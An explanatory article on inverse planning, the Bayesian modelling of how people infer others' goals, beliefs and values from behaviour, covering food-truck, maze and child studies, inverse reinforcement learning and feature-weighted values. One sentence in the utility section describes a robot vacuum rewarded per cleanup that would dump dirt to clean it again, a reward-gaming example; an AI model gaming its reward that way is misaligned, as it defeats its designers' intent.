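# Probabilistic models of human value judgement: inverse planning and its alternatives

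## Values, goals and utility: the ideas the models use

Inverse planning is a method for inferring what a person wants or values from what they do. It starts with a model of how people turn wants and beliefs into actions, then uses probability to work backwards from the actions. Psychologists use it to explain how people interpret one another's behaviour. Computer scientists work on the closely related problem of getting machines to learn what people want by watching them.

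In a common illustration about lunch, a student leaves his office, and a Korean food truck is parked close by. He walks past it and around a building, towards a second parking spot that the building hides from view. He presumably expects to find something there that he prefers to Korean food by enough to justify the extra walk. This conclusion assumes, for instance, that he noticed the near truck and would rather not walk further than he has to. His path alone doesn't establish these assumptions, and without them he may just be taking a walk.

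*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends the story. Three trucks serve the campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two parking spots. The student walks around the building, finds the Lebanese truck, turns around and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this path judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably on the other side. Because the Mexican truck never appeared, viewers could only infer his preference for it by considering his desires and beliefs together. The researchers' inverse planning model produced the same judgements.

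"Value judgement" can mean a judgement of what somebody values, such as that the student values Mexican food, or a judgement of what is good, right or permissible, such as whether it would be all right for him to jump the queue. The second kind can depend on the first. For example, judging how nice someone is can depend on inferring what they want. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which two-year-olds watched two puppets work a musical toy. One puppet managed it at the first try and the other needed several attempts. Both then refused to help a parent who wanted the toy switched on. The toddlers still preferred to play with the competent puppet, but they judged the clumsy one to be nicer. Helping would have taken the clumsy puppet more effort, so its refusal was weaker evidence that it didn't care.

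### The basic concepts

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Somebody who likes coffee better than tea, and tea better than water, might have utilities of 10, 6 and 0. Only the order of these numbers matters when every option is certain, but their sizes also matter when outcomes depend on chance. A vending machine that delivers coffee half the time and water the other half has an expected utility, the average weighted by probability, of 5. A person who maximises expected utility would therefore choose a guaranteed cup of tea over the machine. If the utility of tea were 4 instead, the ranking of the drinks would be the same, but the person would choose the machine.

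The utility of a plan also depends on the effort it takes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues treat utility as the reward a plan brings minus the cost of carrying it out, and they tested whether five-year-olds reason this way. The children saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet chose each snack equally often, the children correctly recognised that it preferred crackers. At equal distances the costs cancel, so crackers must bring the higher reward. The switch to cookies shows only that the difference in reward is smaller than the cost of the extra distance to the crackers.

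A reward function gives a number to each state or action as it occurs, while a utility function scores whole outcomes. A planner, the part of a model that turns values and beliefs into probabilities of actions, adds up the rewards over time. If each stroke in golf has a reward of −1, the best round is the one with the fewest strokes. "Reward" means different things in different fields. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use it only for the benefit of an outcome and subtract the cost separately, whereas a reward function in computer science usually includes both, with effort counted as a negative reward.

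A goal is coarser. It is a state of the world that the person is trying to bring about, such as standing at the far truck. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled goals in simple mazes by giving a simulated agent a small penalty for every move until it reached its goal, and none afterwards. An agent that minimises its total penalty takes the shortest route. The goal is in effect a very simple reward function. A goal alone can't represent how the person ranks the alternatives, such as the student's willingness to settle for Korean food if the Mexican truck failed to turn up.

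A Markov decision process combines these parts in one model, made up of states, actions, transitions and rewards. Golf is again a useful example, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum use it too. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The transitions give the probability of each place where the ball might land, and they are more spread out for difficult shots. The reward is −1 for each stroke. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, so the player can ignore how the ball got where it is.

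An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent knows the current state. The student didn't, because a building blocked his view. The food-truck model therefore used a partially observable version, in which the agent assigns probabilities to the possible states and revises them as he sees more.

Bayes' rule supplies the backwards step. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

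Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(e | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(h | e) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Suppose a colleague goes out for lunch on three days in ten. On those days she puts on her coat at noon nine times in ten. On the other days she puts it on one time in ten, because the office is cold. Today she puts on her coat at noon. The prior times the likelihood is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for going out and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for staying in, so the probability that she is going out is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. Inverse planning is the same calculation with goals, values or beliefs as the hypotheses, actions as the evidence, and a planner providing the likelihoods.

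For larger problems, researchers often write the model as a probabilistic program, a computer program that makes random choices and can be used to infer which choices produced an observed result. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum give a toy program for eye colour, which they call false but perhaps intuitive. One time in ten it picks blue or brown at random, and otherwise it copies the colour of one parent, chosen by a coin flip. Suppose Bob has blue eyes and we want to infer his mother's eye colour. The crudest method is to run the program many times, discard every run in which Bob's eyes are brown, and count the mother's eye colours in the remaining runs. This applies Bayes' rule without writing out the formula, but it can be too slow to use.

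Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, define a cognitive architecture as the fixed structure that frames cognitive processing in the mind. It describes the mechanisms a person brings to any problem, such as memory and learning, whereas a Markov decision process describes the problem itself. Two well-known architectures are ACT-R and Soar. According to Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, they are similar in structure, but ACT-R has mainly aimed to model human behaviour and Soar to build general AI agents. An ACT-R model of a bus driver, an example from *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026), would hold information about what there is to look at and which task comes next. ACT-R stores such information as declarative knowledge (facts) and procedural knowledge (how to do things).

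### Where the method came from

The philosophical precursor of inverse planning is Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes, without mathematics, three ways people predict what things will do. In the physical stance, they rely on physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, they assume that a thing will work as designed, as someone does when setting an alarm clock without knowing or caring what is inside it. In the intentional stance, they treat the thing as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, then which desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. A chess player takes this stance when she expects the computer to leave her knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it. Dennett starts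 by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downwards as circumstances require.

His method predicts behaviour from assumed desires. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe inverse planning as the same principle of rationality applied in reverse. They add that this is much harder, since many different states of mind could explain any one action.

Developmental psychologists developed a thinner version of the idea from studies of infants. The teleological stance of György Gergely and Gergely Csibra relates an action, an end state and the constraints of the situation through a principle of efficiency. *Teleological understanding of actions* gives the example of an agent that jumps into the air on its way to another object. An observer takes reaching the object to be the goal only if there is a barrier to clear, because only then is the jump an efficient means. Csibra and Gergely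 report that infants interpret actions in this way from at least six months of age. Infants can also infer a constraint they cannot see. One-year-olds who see an agent jump on its way to a goal, with part of the scene hidden, infer that there is a barrier in the hidden part.

Csibra and Gergely argue that even a simple expectation that everybody takes the shortest path involves a goal, because a path can only be the shortest one to a particular place. They also point out that infants consider more than length, and can accept a detour as the better option when the direct route means squeezing through a narrow gap.

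None of this requires the infant to think about minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference between explanations with and without mental states using two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a state of the world, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of the chicken. The first answer is simpler, and it is enough as long as the agent sees the world as it is. It fails for the student who walked towards a truck that wasn't there, because his path looks efficient only if the observer attributes a false belief to him. Explaining his behaviour takes theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states.

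In engineering, Kalman posed an early form of the problem, called "inverse optimal control", in 1964 and solved a simple case (McGill University lecture slides, 2024). Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, raised the problem for machine learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first formulation for Markov decision processes. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour, which Ng and Russell assumed to be optimal. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

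Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, a problem the field still faces. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, since nothing the agent does could then be a mistake. They suggested choosing, among the functions that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour score as far as possible above the alternatives. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it isn't evidence about what the agent wants. Identifiability is the general question of whether the available kind of evidence, in any amount, could single out one set of values.

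*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) combined the psychological and computational lines of research. Its model inferred the goals of agents in a simple animated world by inverting a model of roughly rational action. It accounted qualitatively for several inferences that infants make and fitted adults' numerical predictions in a new experiment.

### Three claims about utility

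Because these traditions share their mathematics, it is easy to slide between three claims that have quite different subjects.

One claim about behaviour is that people choose what maximises their utility. Ng and Russell's formulation assumes a version of this by taking the observed behaviour to be optimal.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that when people interpret one another, they assume that others roughly maximise utility. They present this as an account of people's intuitive theory of action, not of action itself. They compare that theory with intuitive physics, which is oversimplified but works well enough for everyday life. They also grant that utility theory fails to predict what people do in many important economic settings.

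One design proposal is that a machine should infer a utility function from human behaviour and then maximise it. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from a series on how machines might learn human values, sets out this proposal to examine it.

Accepting one of these claims about utility doesn't require accepting the others. Observers might assume that the people they watch maximise utility, and be wrong. Someone might also think that people do maximise utility and still not want a machine to do it for them.

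The design claim attracts interest because the obvious alternative, writing down what the machine should do, works badly. If a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe the general problem that a reinforcement learning agent optimises only the features in its reward function and is indifferent to the rest. Designers must therefore also specify the much larger set of things the agent should not do, many of which they don't think of because the world around them already satisfies the relevant preferences.

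Copying people avoids some of this trouble, but *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation can at best match human performance. To do better than a person, a machine has to distinguish what the person wanted from the mistakes they made in pursuing it. If a robot sent to fetch lunch merely copied the student, it would go round the building, look at the Lebanese truck and come back with Korean food. A robot that correctly inferred what he wanted and believed could check where the Mexican truck was parked that day and save him the walk.

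## Building a basic inverse planning model

To infer what the student wants, a model needs a list of hypotheses about his tastes, a prior for each hypothesis, and a planner that gives the probability of his walk under each one. Bayes' rule then combines the priors with these probabilities. The food truck example is small enough to work out by hand if we remove the building for now, so that he can see a Mexican truck in the far spot.

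### The calculation by hand

The student is standing at the Korean truck, and the Mexican truck is another 3 units of walking away. The four hypotheses are that Mexican food is worth 0, 2, 4 or 6 units more to him than Korean food, on the same scale as the walking. With no other information, each gets a prior of 0.25. A fuller model would use a finer grid and allow for people who prefer Korean food.

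If he always took the better option, he would walk on whenever the difference was more than 3 and stop otherwise. Most inverse planning models use softmax choice instead, a rule on which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(action) = exp(β × utility of the action) / the sum of exp(β × utility) over all available actions.

The number β sets how reliably he chooses the best action. With only two options, the rule depends on the gap between them. If Mexican food is worth d more than Korean, walking on is better by d − 3, and

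P(walks on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (d − 3))).

For d = 4 and β = 1, this gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73.

The student walks on. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each of the four probabilities by its prior of 0.25, then divide each product by their sum, 0.5. The table gives the results for β = 1 and for a less reliable chooser with β = 0.5.

| Extra value of Mexican food | Chance of walking on (β = 1) | Posterior (β = 1) | Chance of walking on (β = 0.5) | Posterior (β = 0.5) |
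|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The same walk is weaker evidence when β is lower, because a careless chooser might have walked on anyway. At β = 0 he would choose at random, so the posterior would equal the prior. A perfectly reliable chooser would always walk on at 4 or 6 and never at 0 or 2. His walk would rule out 0 and 2 but couldn't distinguish 4 from 6, which would each have a posterior probability of 0.5. Assuming some noise therefore makes the model less certain that he prefers Mexican food by enough to justify the walk, but lets it favour a strong preference over a moderate one.

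The model updates on further behaviour by using one day's posterior as the next day's prior, which assumes that his tastes stay the same. If he faces the same choice the next day and walks on again, the posteriors (with β = 1) become roughly 0, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. If he stops at the Korean truck instead, they become 0.09, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.09. One choice each way suggests that the difference in value is close to the cost of the walk. A longer walk is stronger evidence of his preference. If the Mexican truck is 5 units away on the second day and he still goes to it, the probability that the difference is 6 rises to 0.77.

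### From single choices to whole paths

Most of the small choices a person makes while crossing a room only make sense given where the person is going, so the planner has to look ahead. In the 2009 maze experiments, Baker and colleagues gave every straight step a penalty of 1 and every diagonal step a penalty of √2. Standing still also had a penalty of 1, because an agent with a goal should keep moving. For each possible goal, the planner calculates the total penalty for getting there from every square, and uses this to find the value of each available step. The softmax rule turns these values into probabilities, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

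Suppose an agent chooses between two steps, one a unit better for reaching goal A and the other a unit better for reaching goal B. With β = 2, the agent takes the better step for its goal 88% of the time, so observing the step that is better for A multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4. With β = 0.5, it takes the better step only 62% of the time, and the same observation multiplies the odds by about 1.6. With a low β, the model therefore needs more observations to become confident about a goal, and more contrary observations to reverse that conclusion.

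The model also needs a prior over goals, and there is more than one reasonable choice. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down the street, stops suddenly, and runs back the other way. They compared three versions of the model that would explain her behaviour differently:

- With one fixed goal, the only explanation is that she pursues it erratically.
- With goals that can change, she may have changed her mind. A parameter sets the probability of a change after each action.
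- With subgoals, she may have had an errand to do first, such as posting a letter. Another parameter sets how likely people are to have such a subgoal.

A much simpler alternative was the heuristic that an agent's goal is probably whatever it most recently moved towards. This is an extreme case of the changing-goal model, in which goals can change so freely after every action that only the latest move is evidence of the current goal.

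In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving around a room. The researchers told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood between the starting point and places A and B. Each animation stopped before the alien arrived, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's posterior using a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. They set parameters such as β using some of the animations and computed the correlation on the rest, so that a model wouldn't score higher merely because it had more parameters to adjust.

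The correlations were 0.82 for one fixed goal, 0.97 for changing goals, 0.93 for subgoals and 0.96 for the heuristic. By this measure, the heuristic, which doesn't plan, is almost as good as the best inverse planning model and better than the other two.

The heuristic does so well because most of the animations are easy. When an alien follows the shortest path to a single place, its latest move and its whole path point to the same goal, and almost any sensible rule will find it. The trials on which the heuristic and the changing-goal model differ have a gap in the wall. In one of them, the alien goes around the wall although it could have gone through the gap. By the tenth step, its latest moves fit A and B equally well, so the heuristic rates the two about the same. The viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The changing-goal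 model made the same inference. All of the heuristic's outliers came from trials of this kind, at the tenth and eleventh steps.

When the alien turned clearly towards B at the eleventh step, viewers and the changing-goal model switched to B, but the fixed-goal model continued to favour A because of all the earlier evidence. The gap trials are better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlations are, because only a model that compares the route taken with the routes available can explain why a gap the alien never used affected viewers' judgements. The overall correlations differed only slightly (0.97 versus 0.96), although the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032).

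Participants in two further experiments had different tasks. In one, 16 new participants saw an entire path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the other, 23 participants watched up to four complete trips by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

| Model | Goal while the path unfolds | Earlier goal, judged afterwards | Route from a new starting place |
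|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic does badly overall only in the last experiment. If an alien keeps passing through the same spot for no apparent reason, it probably wants to visit that spot, and viewers predicted that it would do so again. The subgoal model made the same prediction. The changing-goal model and the heuristic treated each detour as a change of goal, which gave no basis for predicting the same detour next time.

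Adding subgoals also carries a risk, because a long enough list of them can explain any path perfectly. Bayes' rule protects against this. A subgoal raises the likelihood of a path with a detour, but a more complex goal has a lower prior, so it is favoured only when the detour is large or repeated. If a commuter strays a few metres on her way home, she probably has no errand, but an errand becomes the likelier explanation if she goes several blocks out of her way at the same place every evening.

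No version of the model fitted best in every experiment. The β of the best-fitting version also changed, from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the value in the second experiment may have been low because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, or because judging an earlier goal was harder. Either way, β partly describes what viewers expect in a particular task, so a value fitted in one task can't safely be used in another.

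### Adding beliefs and perception

If we put the building back, the student no longer knows whether the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, so where he walks now depends on how likely he thinks each possibility is.

This makes his behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose that walking to the far spot lowers his utility by 3 units, or by 6 in total if he has to come back for Korean food. If he is certain that the Mexican truck is there and values it at 6 more than the Korean one, going is better by 3. If he thinks the chance is only even, the same preference makes going worse by 1.5 on average, and with β = 1 the probability that he goes falls from 0.95 to 0.18. However, if he values Mexican food at 15 more, going is better by 3 again even with an even chance. He is as likely to set off with a strong preference and doubt as with a moderate preference and certainty,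 so the model has to consider his beliefs and desires together.

The food-truck model of 2017 does this with its partially observable Markov decision process. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the inference as

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated beliefs, desires) × P(updated beliefs | percepts, initial beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(initial beliefs, desires, situation).

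The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total. Its last factor is the prior. The other three make up the likelihood, and they are easiest to follow in the order in which things happen:

- P(percepts | situation) covers what the student can see. In the model this is everything in his line of sight, so the far spot comes into view only when he rounds the building.
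- P(updated beliefs | percepts, initial beliefs) covers what he concludes. He is himself a Bayesian, who combines what he sees with what he already believed.
- P(action | updated beliefs, desires) covers what he does. This is the softmax planner again, with a small cost for every step.

The observer in the model runs this process for many combinations of initial beliefs and desires and tracks how well each one explains the path. In one animation, the student rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back for Korean food. He would have had no reason to go and look if Korean had been his favourite, and he would have stayed if it had been Lebanese. A preference for Mexican food explains both halves of the walk, but only if he began with a reasonable hope of finding it. When the animation stops as he first sees the far truck, before he turns back, the model's conclusions and the viewers'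 are both weaker, because they are based only on the fact that he paused.

The first experiment used 73 scenarios of this type. The 16 participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed was in the far spot. The researchers compared the full model with three alternatives. TrueBelief is the same model except that the student always knows where the trucks are. NoCost assumes that he doesn't mind how far he walks. MotionHeuristic has no planner and predicts the ratings from how far the student moves towards each truck, using ten weights fitted to the data.

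| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief fails on belief ratings because it can't represent a mistaken belief. Its results on desires are also weaker. Without false beliefs, it can't explain well why the student would walk to a truck that isn't there, so it gets his tastes wrong too. NoCost fails because it ignores the effort of walking. Walking past the Korean truck is evidence of what the student wants and expects only if he would rather avoid the extra walk.

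The heuristic, though, does as well as the full model on beliefs. Its predictions fall mostly into two clusters with little variation within either, which is enough for a high correlation when the ratings fall into roughly the same two groups. A correlation can be high when a model gets the broad pattern right, even if it misses finer differences.

The full model benefits from this too. The scenarios belong to seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back", and averaging within these types raises the model's correlations to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. Once the researchers controlled for scenario type, its predictions for individual scenarios had essentially no remaining relationship with the desire ratings (partial correlation 0.07). These ratings barely varied within a type, so there was little for the model to explain. For beliefs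 the partial correlation was 0.28, which suggests that the model captures some of the effect of small differences in layout. The researchers had also excluded five further scenarios because they couldn't be reconciled with a rational agent, so the figures don't show how the model would handle behaviour that looks irrational.

A second experiment gives the planner a clearer advantage. In it, 176 people saw only a walker's path and had to infer where three food carts were. They knew that the walker preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, that he would keep looking until he found the best cart that was open, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. On one path, he looks at the north spot, goes on far enough to see the west spot, and returns to the north. Most participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian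 cart in the east. This makes sense if he passed up Burmese food in the hope of something better, found the Afghan cart closed, and came back.

The full model's correlation with these judgements was 0.91, against 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.61 for the heuristic and 0.46 for NoCost. The heuristic also needed a new set of 48 weights for the new question. The planning model used the same account of seeing, believing and acting and simply solved for a different unknown. This is a stronger argument for it than its fit in the first experiment, where a set of motion cues could match it on half of the task. (Models that dispense with a planner altogether have a section of their own later.)

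### Separating costs from rewards

The food-truck model assigns everyone the same cost per step, but some people find a flight of stairs much harder than others do. If we don't know how hard the student finds walking, his trip to the far truck could mean that he loves Mexican food or that he doesn't mind the exercise. In the hand calculation, an extra value of 6 with a cost of 3 and an extra value of 4 with a cost of 1 both make walking on better by 3, so the planner gives walking on the same probability in both cases.

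The naive utility calculus treats both quantities as unknown. On this theory of how people interpret one another, an observer infers the reward and the cost together:

P(rewards, costs | action) ∝ P(action | rewards, costs) × P(rewards, costs).

A single action is usually consistent with many combinations of costs and rewards. Observers can narrow these down by using what they know about the costs to infer the rewards, or the reverse. They can also use facts that hold for everyone, such as that two cookies are better than one and that a high wall is harder to climb than a low one. Choosing to do nothing is informative too, since on this account an agent won't act if the cost of every plan exceeds its reward.

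In their 2016 review, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say their account goes further than the teleological stance because it also covers how agents choose their goals and how their abilities affect that choice. It also covers social motives, since someone who wants to help gets part of her reward from another person's success.

The best evidence comes from experiments with young children, who are unlikely to have learned any of this as a theory. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I’d do anything for a cookie (but I won’t do that)*, ran a version of the crackers-and-cookies test that used a low box and a tall, tiring one instead of different distances. Twelve of 16 five- and six-year-olds correctly named the puppet's favourite treat. In a control condition where the treats were always equally easy to reach, only 7 of 16 gave the corresponding answer, about what guessing would produce.

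Another experiment ran the inference in the opposite direction, from preferences and choices to ability. Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, and Grover liked both equally. When both snacks were on the low box, each puppet took the cookie. When the cookie was moved to the tall box, each took the cracker. The experimenter had told the children that only one puppet could climb the tall box, and asked which one couldn't. Twelve of 16 children chose Cookie Monster. The puppets had made the same choices and neither had tried to climb, so the children could only have used the difference in preferences. Grover had little reason to climb for a cookie when he liked crackers just as much, whereas Cookie Monster took the cracker even though he preferred the cookie. A second group saw a version with clovers and daisies, in which Grover had the strong preference, and 13 of 16 named Grover.

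Children can also design this kind of test themselves. Sixteen children were told that a puppet preferred one of two treats, then asked where to put the treats to find out whether he could climb. Fourteen put the preferred treat on the tall box. If it had been on the low box, he would have taken it whether or not he could climb, so the children would have learned nothing about his ability. *Children’s understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, 2015) is the journal version of this work and reports four experiments with 96 children.

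The children's inferences also allow for ignorance. In a study that the 2016 review describes, two puppets both chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck". Four-year-olds correctly identified this puppet as the one who had never seen the fruits before. They evidently understood that people choose based on the reward they expect, which may differ from the reward they get.

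It is less clear how early this begins. Infants who see an agent jump over a barrier expect it to go straight once the barrier is gone, but they might only have learned that agents move in straight lines when nothing is in the way. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) tested this using two curved paths. Twenty infants watched a ball jump over barriers of various heights, always just high enough to clear them, until they lost interest. The ball then cleared a very low barrier with either a small jump, which the infants had never seen, or a high one like those they had been watching. They looked longer at the high jump (16.2 seconds on average, against 11.4), which psychologists take as a sign that it was unexpected.

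A rule that favours straight lines can't explain the infants' expectations, because it doesn't rank one curved path above another. The infants also weren't simply expecting the ball to carry on as before, because in a further experiment they expected an efficient jump even from a ball that had previously jumped for no reason. These results support the view that a fairly general idea of cost develops early. The experiments don't test whether six-month-olds weigh cost against reward, because the ball's goal never changed.

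The studies with children are also a less strict test of the theory than the maze and food-truck experiments. In most of them, children choose between two answers, so the results show that their inferences go in the direction the theory predicts, but not that the sizes of those inferences match what a particular planner and prior would imply.

### Bodies, blocks and collisions

Each of these models represents the agent simply as a point moving on a grid or a puppet choosing between two boxes. Real actions depend on having hands, how heavy objects are and what falls over. Two projects from 2026 put a physics simulator inside the planner to test whether inverse planning still works.

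In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) built GenEA (Generative Embodied Agent), a model that plans how to move blocks into a target arrangement. It searches for plans at three levels. The top level lists actions, such as picking up a block, putting it down temporarily or fixing it in its final place. The middle level computes how the arms would move, with some random error. The bottom level simulates gravity and contact between the blocks, so the model can find plans that a purely geometric planner would miss, such as pulling out one block so that those above it drop into place. The probability of a plan falls exponentially as the kinetic energy of its movements rises, much as in softmax choice.

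In the first experiment, 60 participants saw pictures of block arrangements. In some trials they saw a hand grasping a block and judged which of two structures the person was trying to build. In others they saw the structures before and after and judged which of two actions had come first. GenEA's preferences correlated with the participants' at r = .88. It did significantly better than all the alternatives: a standard robotics planner that was identical apart from the physics, simple measures of how many blocks still had to move or how far, and ChatGPT v5.0 working from images and instructions.

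The same model predicted whether people thought a builder had used one hand or two (r = .93), and how hard they thought it would be to cross a row of platforms (r = .91). The platform crossings show most directly what the physics contributes. On average, people rated crossings with wooden platforms as harder than otherwise identical ones with stone platforms, which are heavier and less likely to topple. GenEA's predictions showed the same difference, but those of the planner without physics were the same for both materials. The r = .88 warrants caution because it comes from only 17 distinct block puzzles, repeated in different colours.

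Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, applied a similar idea to scenes with two agents. In their 500 animations, the agents are trapezoids in a walled space with coloured landmarks and circles they can push or pull. The agents differ in size and strength and can see only part of the scene. Each has one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red landmark or keeping away from the other agent, and their relationship may be friendly, neutral or hostile.

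A hypothesis in their model, SIMPLE, specifies each agent's goal, strength and attitude to the other. The model simulates the whole scene under a hypothesis and compares the simulated movements with the real ones. The closer the match, the higher the likelihood. SIMPLE also has a parameter named β, but it controls how heavily the model penalises a mismatch between the two sets of movements, not how reliably an agent picks its best action. There are far too many hypotheses to try them all, so the model starts with plausible guesses and improves them. A later section explains this type of method.

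SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with the distribution of human answers at r = 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships on 100 test animations judged by 200 people. The three baselines all had correlations below 0.6: SocialGNN, a neural network trained on the animations; Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that can interpret video; and an inverse planning model that used only simple facts such as "the agent is touching the circle", with no physics. This last model often correctly classified two agents as acting independently, but in those same scenes it identified their goals only 35% of the time. Knowing that an agent is heading for a circle isn't enough to determine whether the agent is strong enough to move the circle, or where it would move it.

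Both projects provide good evidence for including physics, because in each, an otherwise similar version without it does worse. They are weaker evidence about neural networks in general. ChatGPT v5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have much more capable successors, and these results don't show how those would do. SIMPLE also has a built-in advantage at recovering the true goals, because the animations come from simulated agents in a physical world, which is the kind of process it reverses. Agreement with human viewers is a fairer test, and SIMPLE still agrees with viewers less than they agree with each other. When the researchers split the viewers into two random groups, the groups' answers correlated at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships.

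SIMPLE is least accurate when two agents want the same object in different places. It inferred the right goal in 59% of such cases, with a wide margin of error, compared with 76% for people. In one animation, the green agent steals a blue circle from the red agent to take it to a different landmark. SIMPLE correctly inferred the red agent's goal, but attributed the theft mainly to an intention to hinder the red agent.

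## Choosing how to represent what a person values

An inverse planning model can only infer values it can represent. SIMPLE, the model of agents pushing circles around, chose among 36 goals, so it could not have inferred that an agent wanted to push a circle twice around the room. A richer representation would allow that inference, but would also give the model many more hypotheses to compare, and more of them would fit any given behaviour.

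| Representation | Example | What makes inference costly | When it applies to a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of goals | Get to the Mexican truck | Little: one planning problem per goal | The new goal is already on the list |
| Weights on features | Time matters twice as much as fuel | Features that vary together are hard to separate | The new option has the same features |
| Logically combined desires | Coffee or tea, then a scone | The number of combinations grows very fast | The same things are available, in any layout |
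| Goals as programs | One point for each ball thrown into the bin | There are endlessly many programs, and each needs its own plan | The program's terms apply to the new setting |
| Network of instrumental values | Vaccination, in order to avoid flu | The model must also infer beliefs about causes | The new outcome affects something the person is known to value |

A list of possible goals takes the least computation, but it may leave out the person's true goal. Because the posterior probabilities must add up to 1, the model then divides all the probability among the wrong goals, and it can assign a very high probability to whichever one best fits the person's behaviour.

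### Weights on features

Instead of listing outcomes, a model can describe each one by its features and infer how much the person cares about each feature. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver with two routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency (time) and −2.0 for sustainability (fuel). The highway takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel, so it scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

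city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4.

She takes the highway, even though it is slower and she cares more about efficiency than sustainability. She would switch to the city route if efficiency had more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. Her choice therefore shows only that the ratio is below about 2.7, and choices between other pairs of routes would narrow the range further.

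Once the model has the weights, it can predict her choice between any two routes with known time and fuel use, including routes she has never driven. But the weights depend on the units, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change them even though nothing about the driver had changed.

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a lack of another. People who think some values are incommensurable would deny this. A weighted sum also treats each feature separately, but someone who takes milk only in coffee doesn't attach a fixed value to milk. Economists have standard formulas for goods that work together like this and for substitutes such as tea and coffee. *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (Evans, 2015) and *Learning Structured Preferences* (Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum) use such formulas in Bayesian inference.

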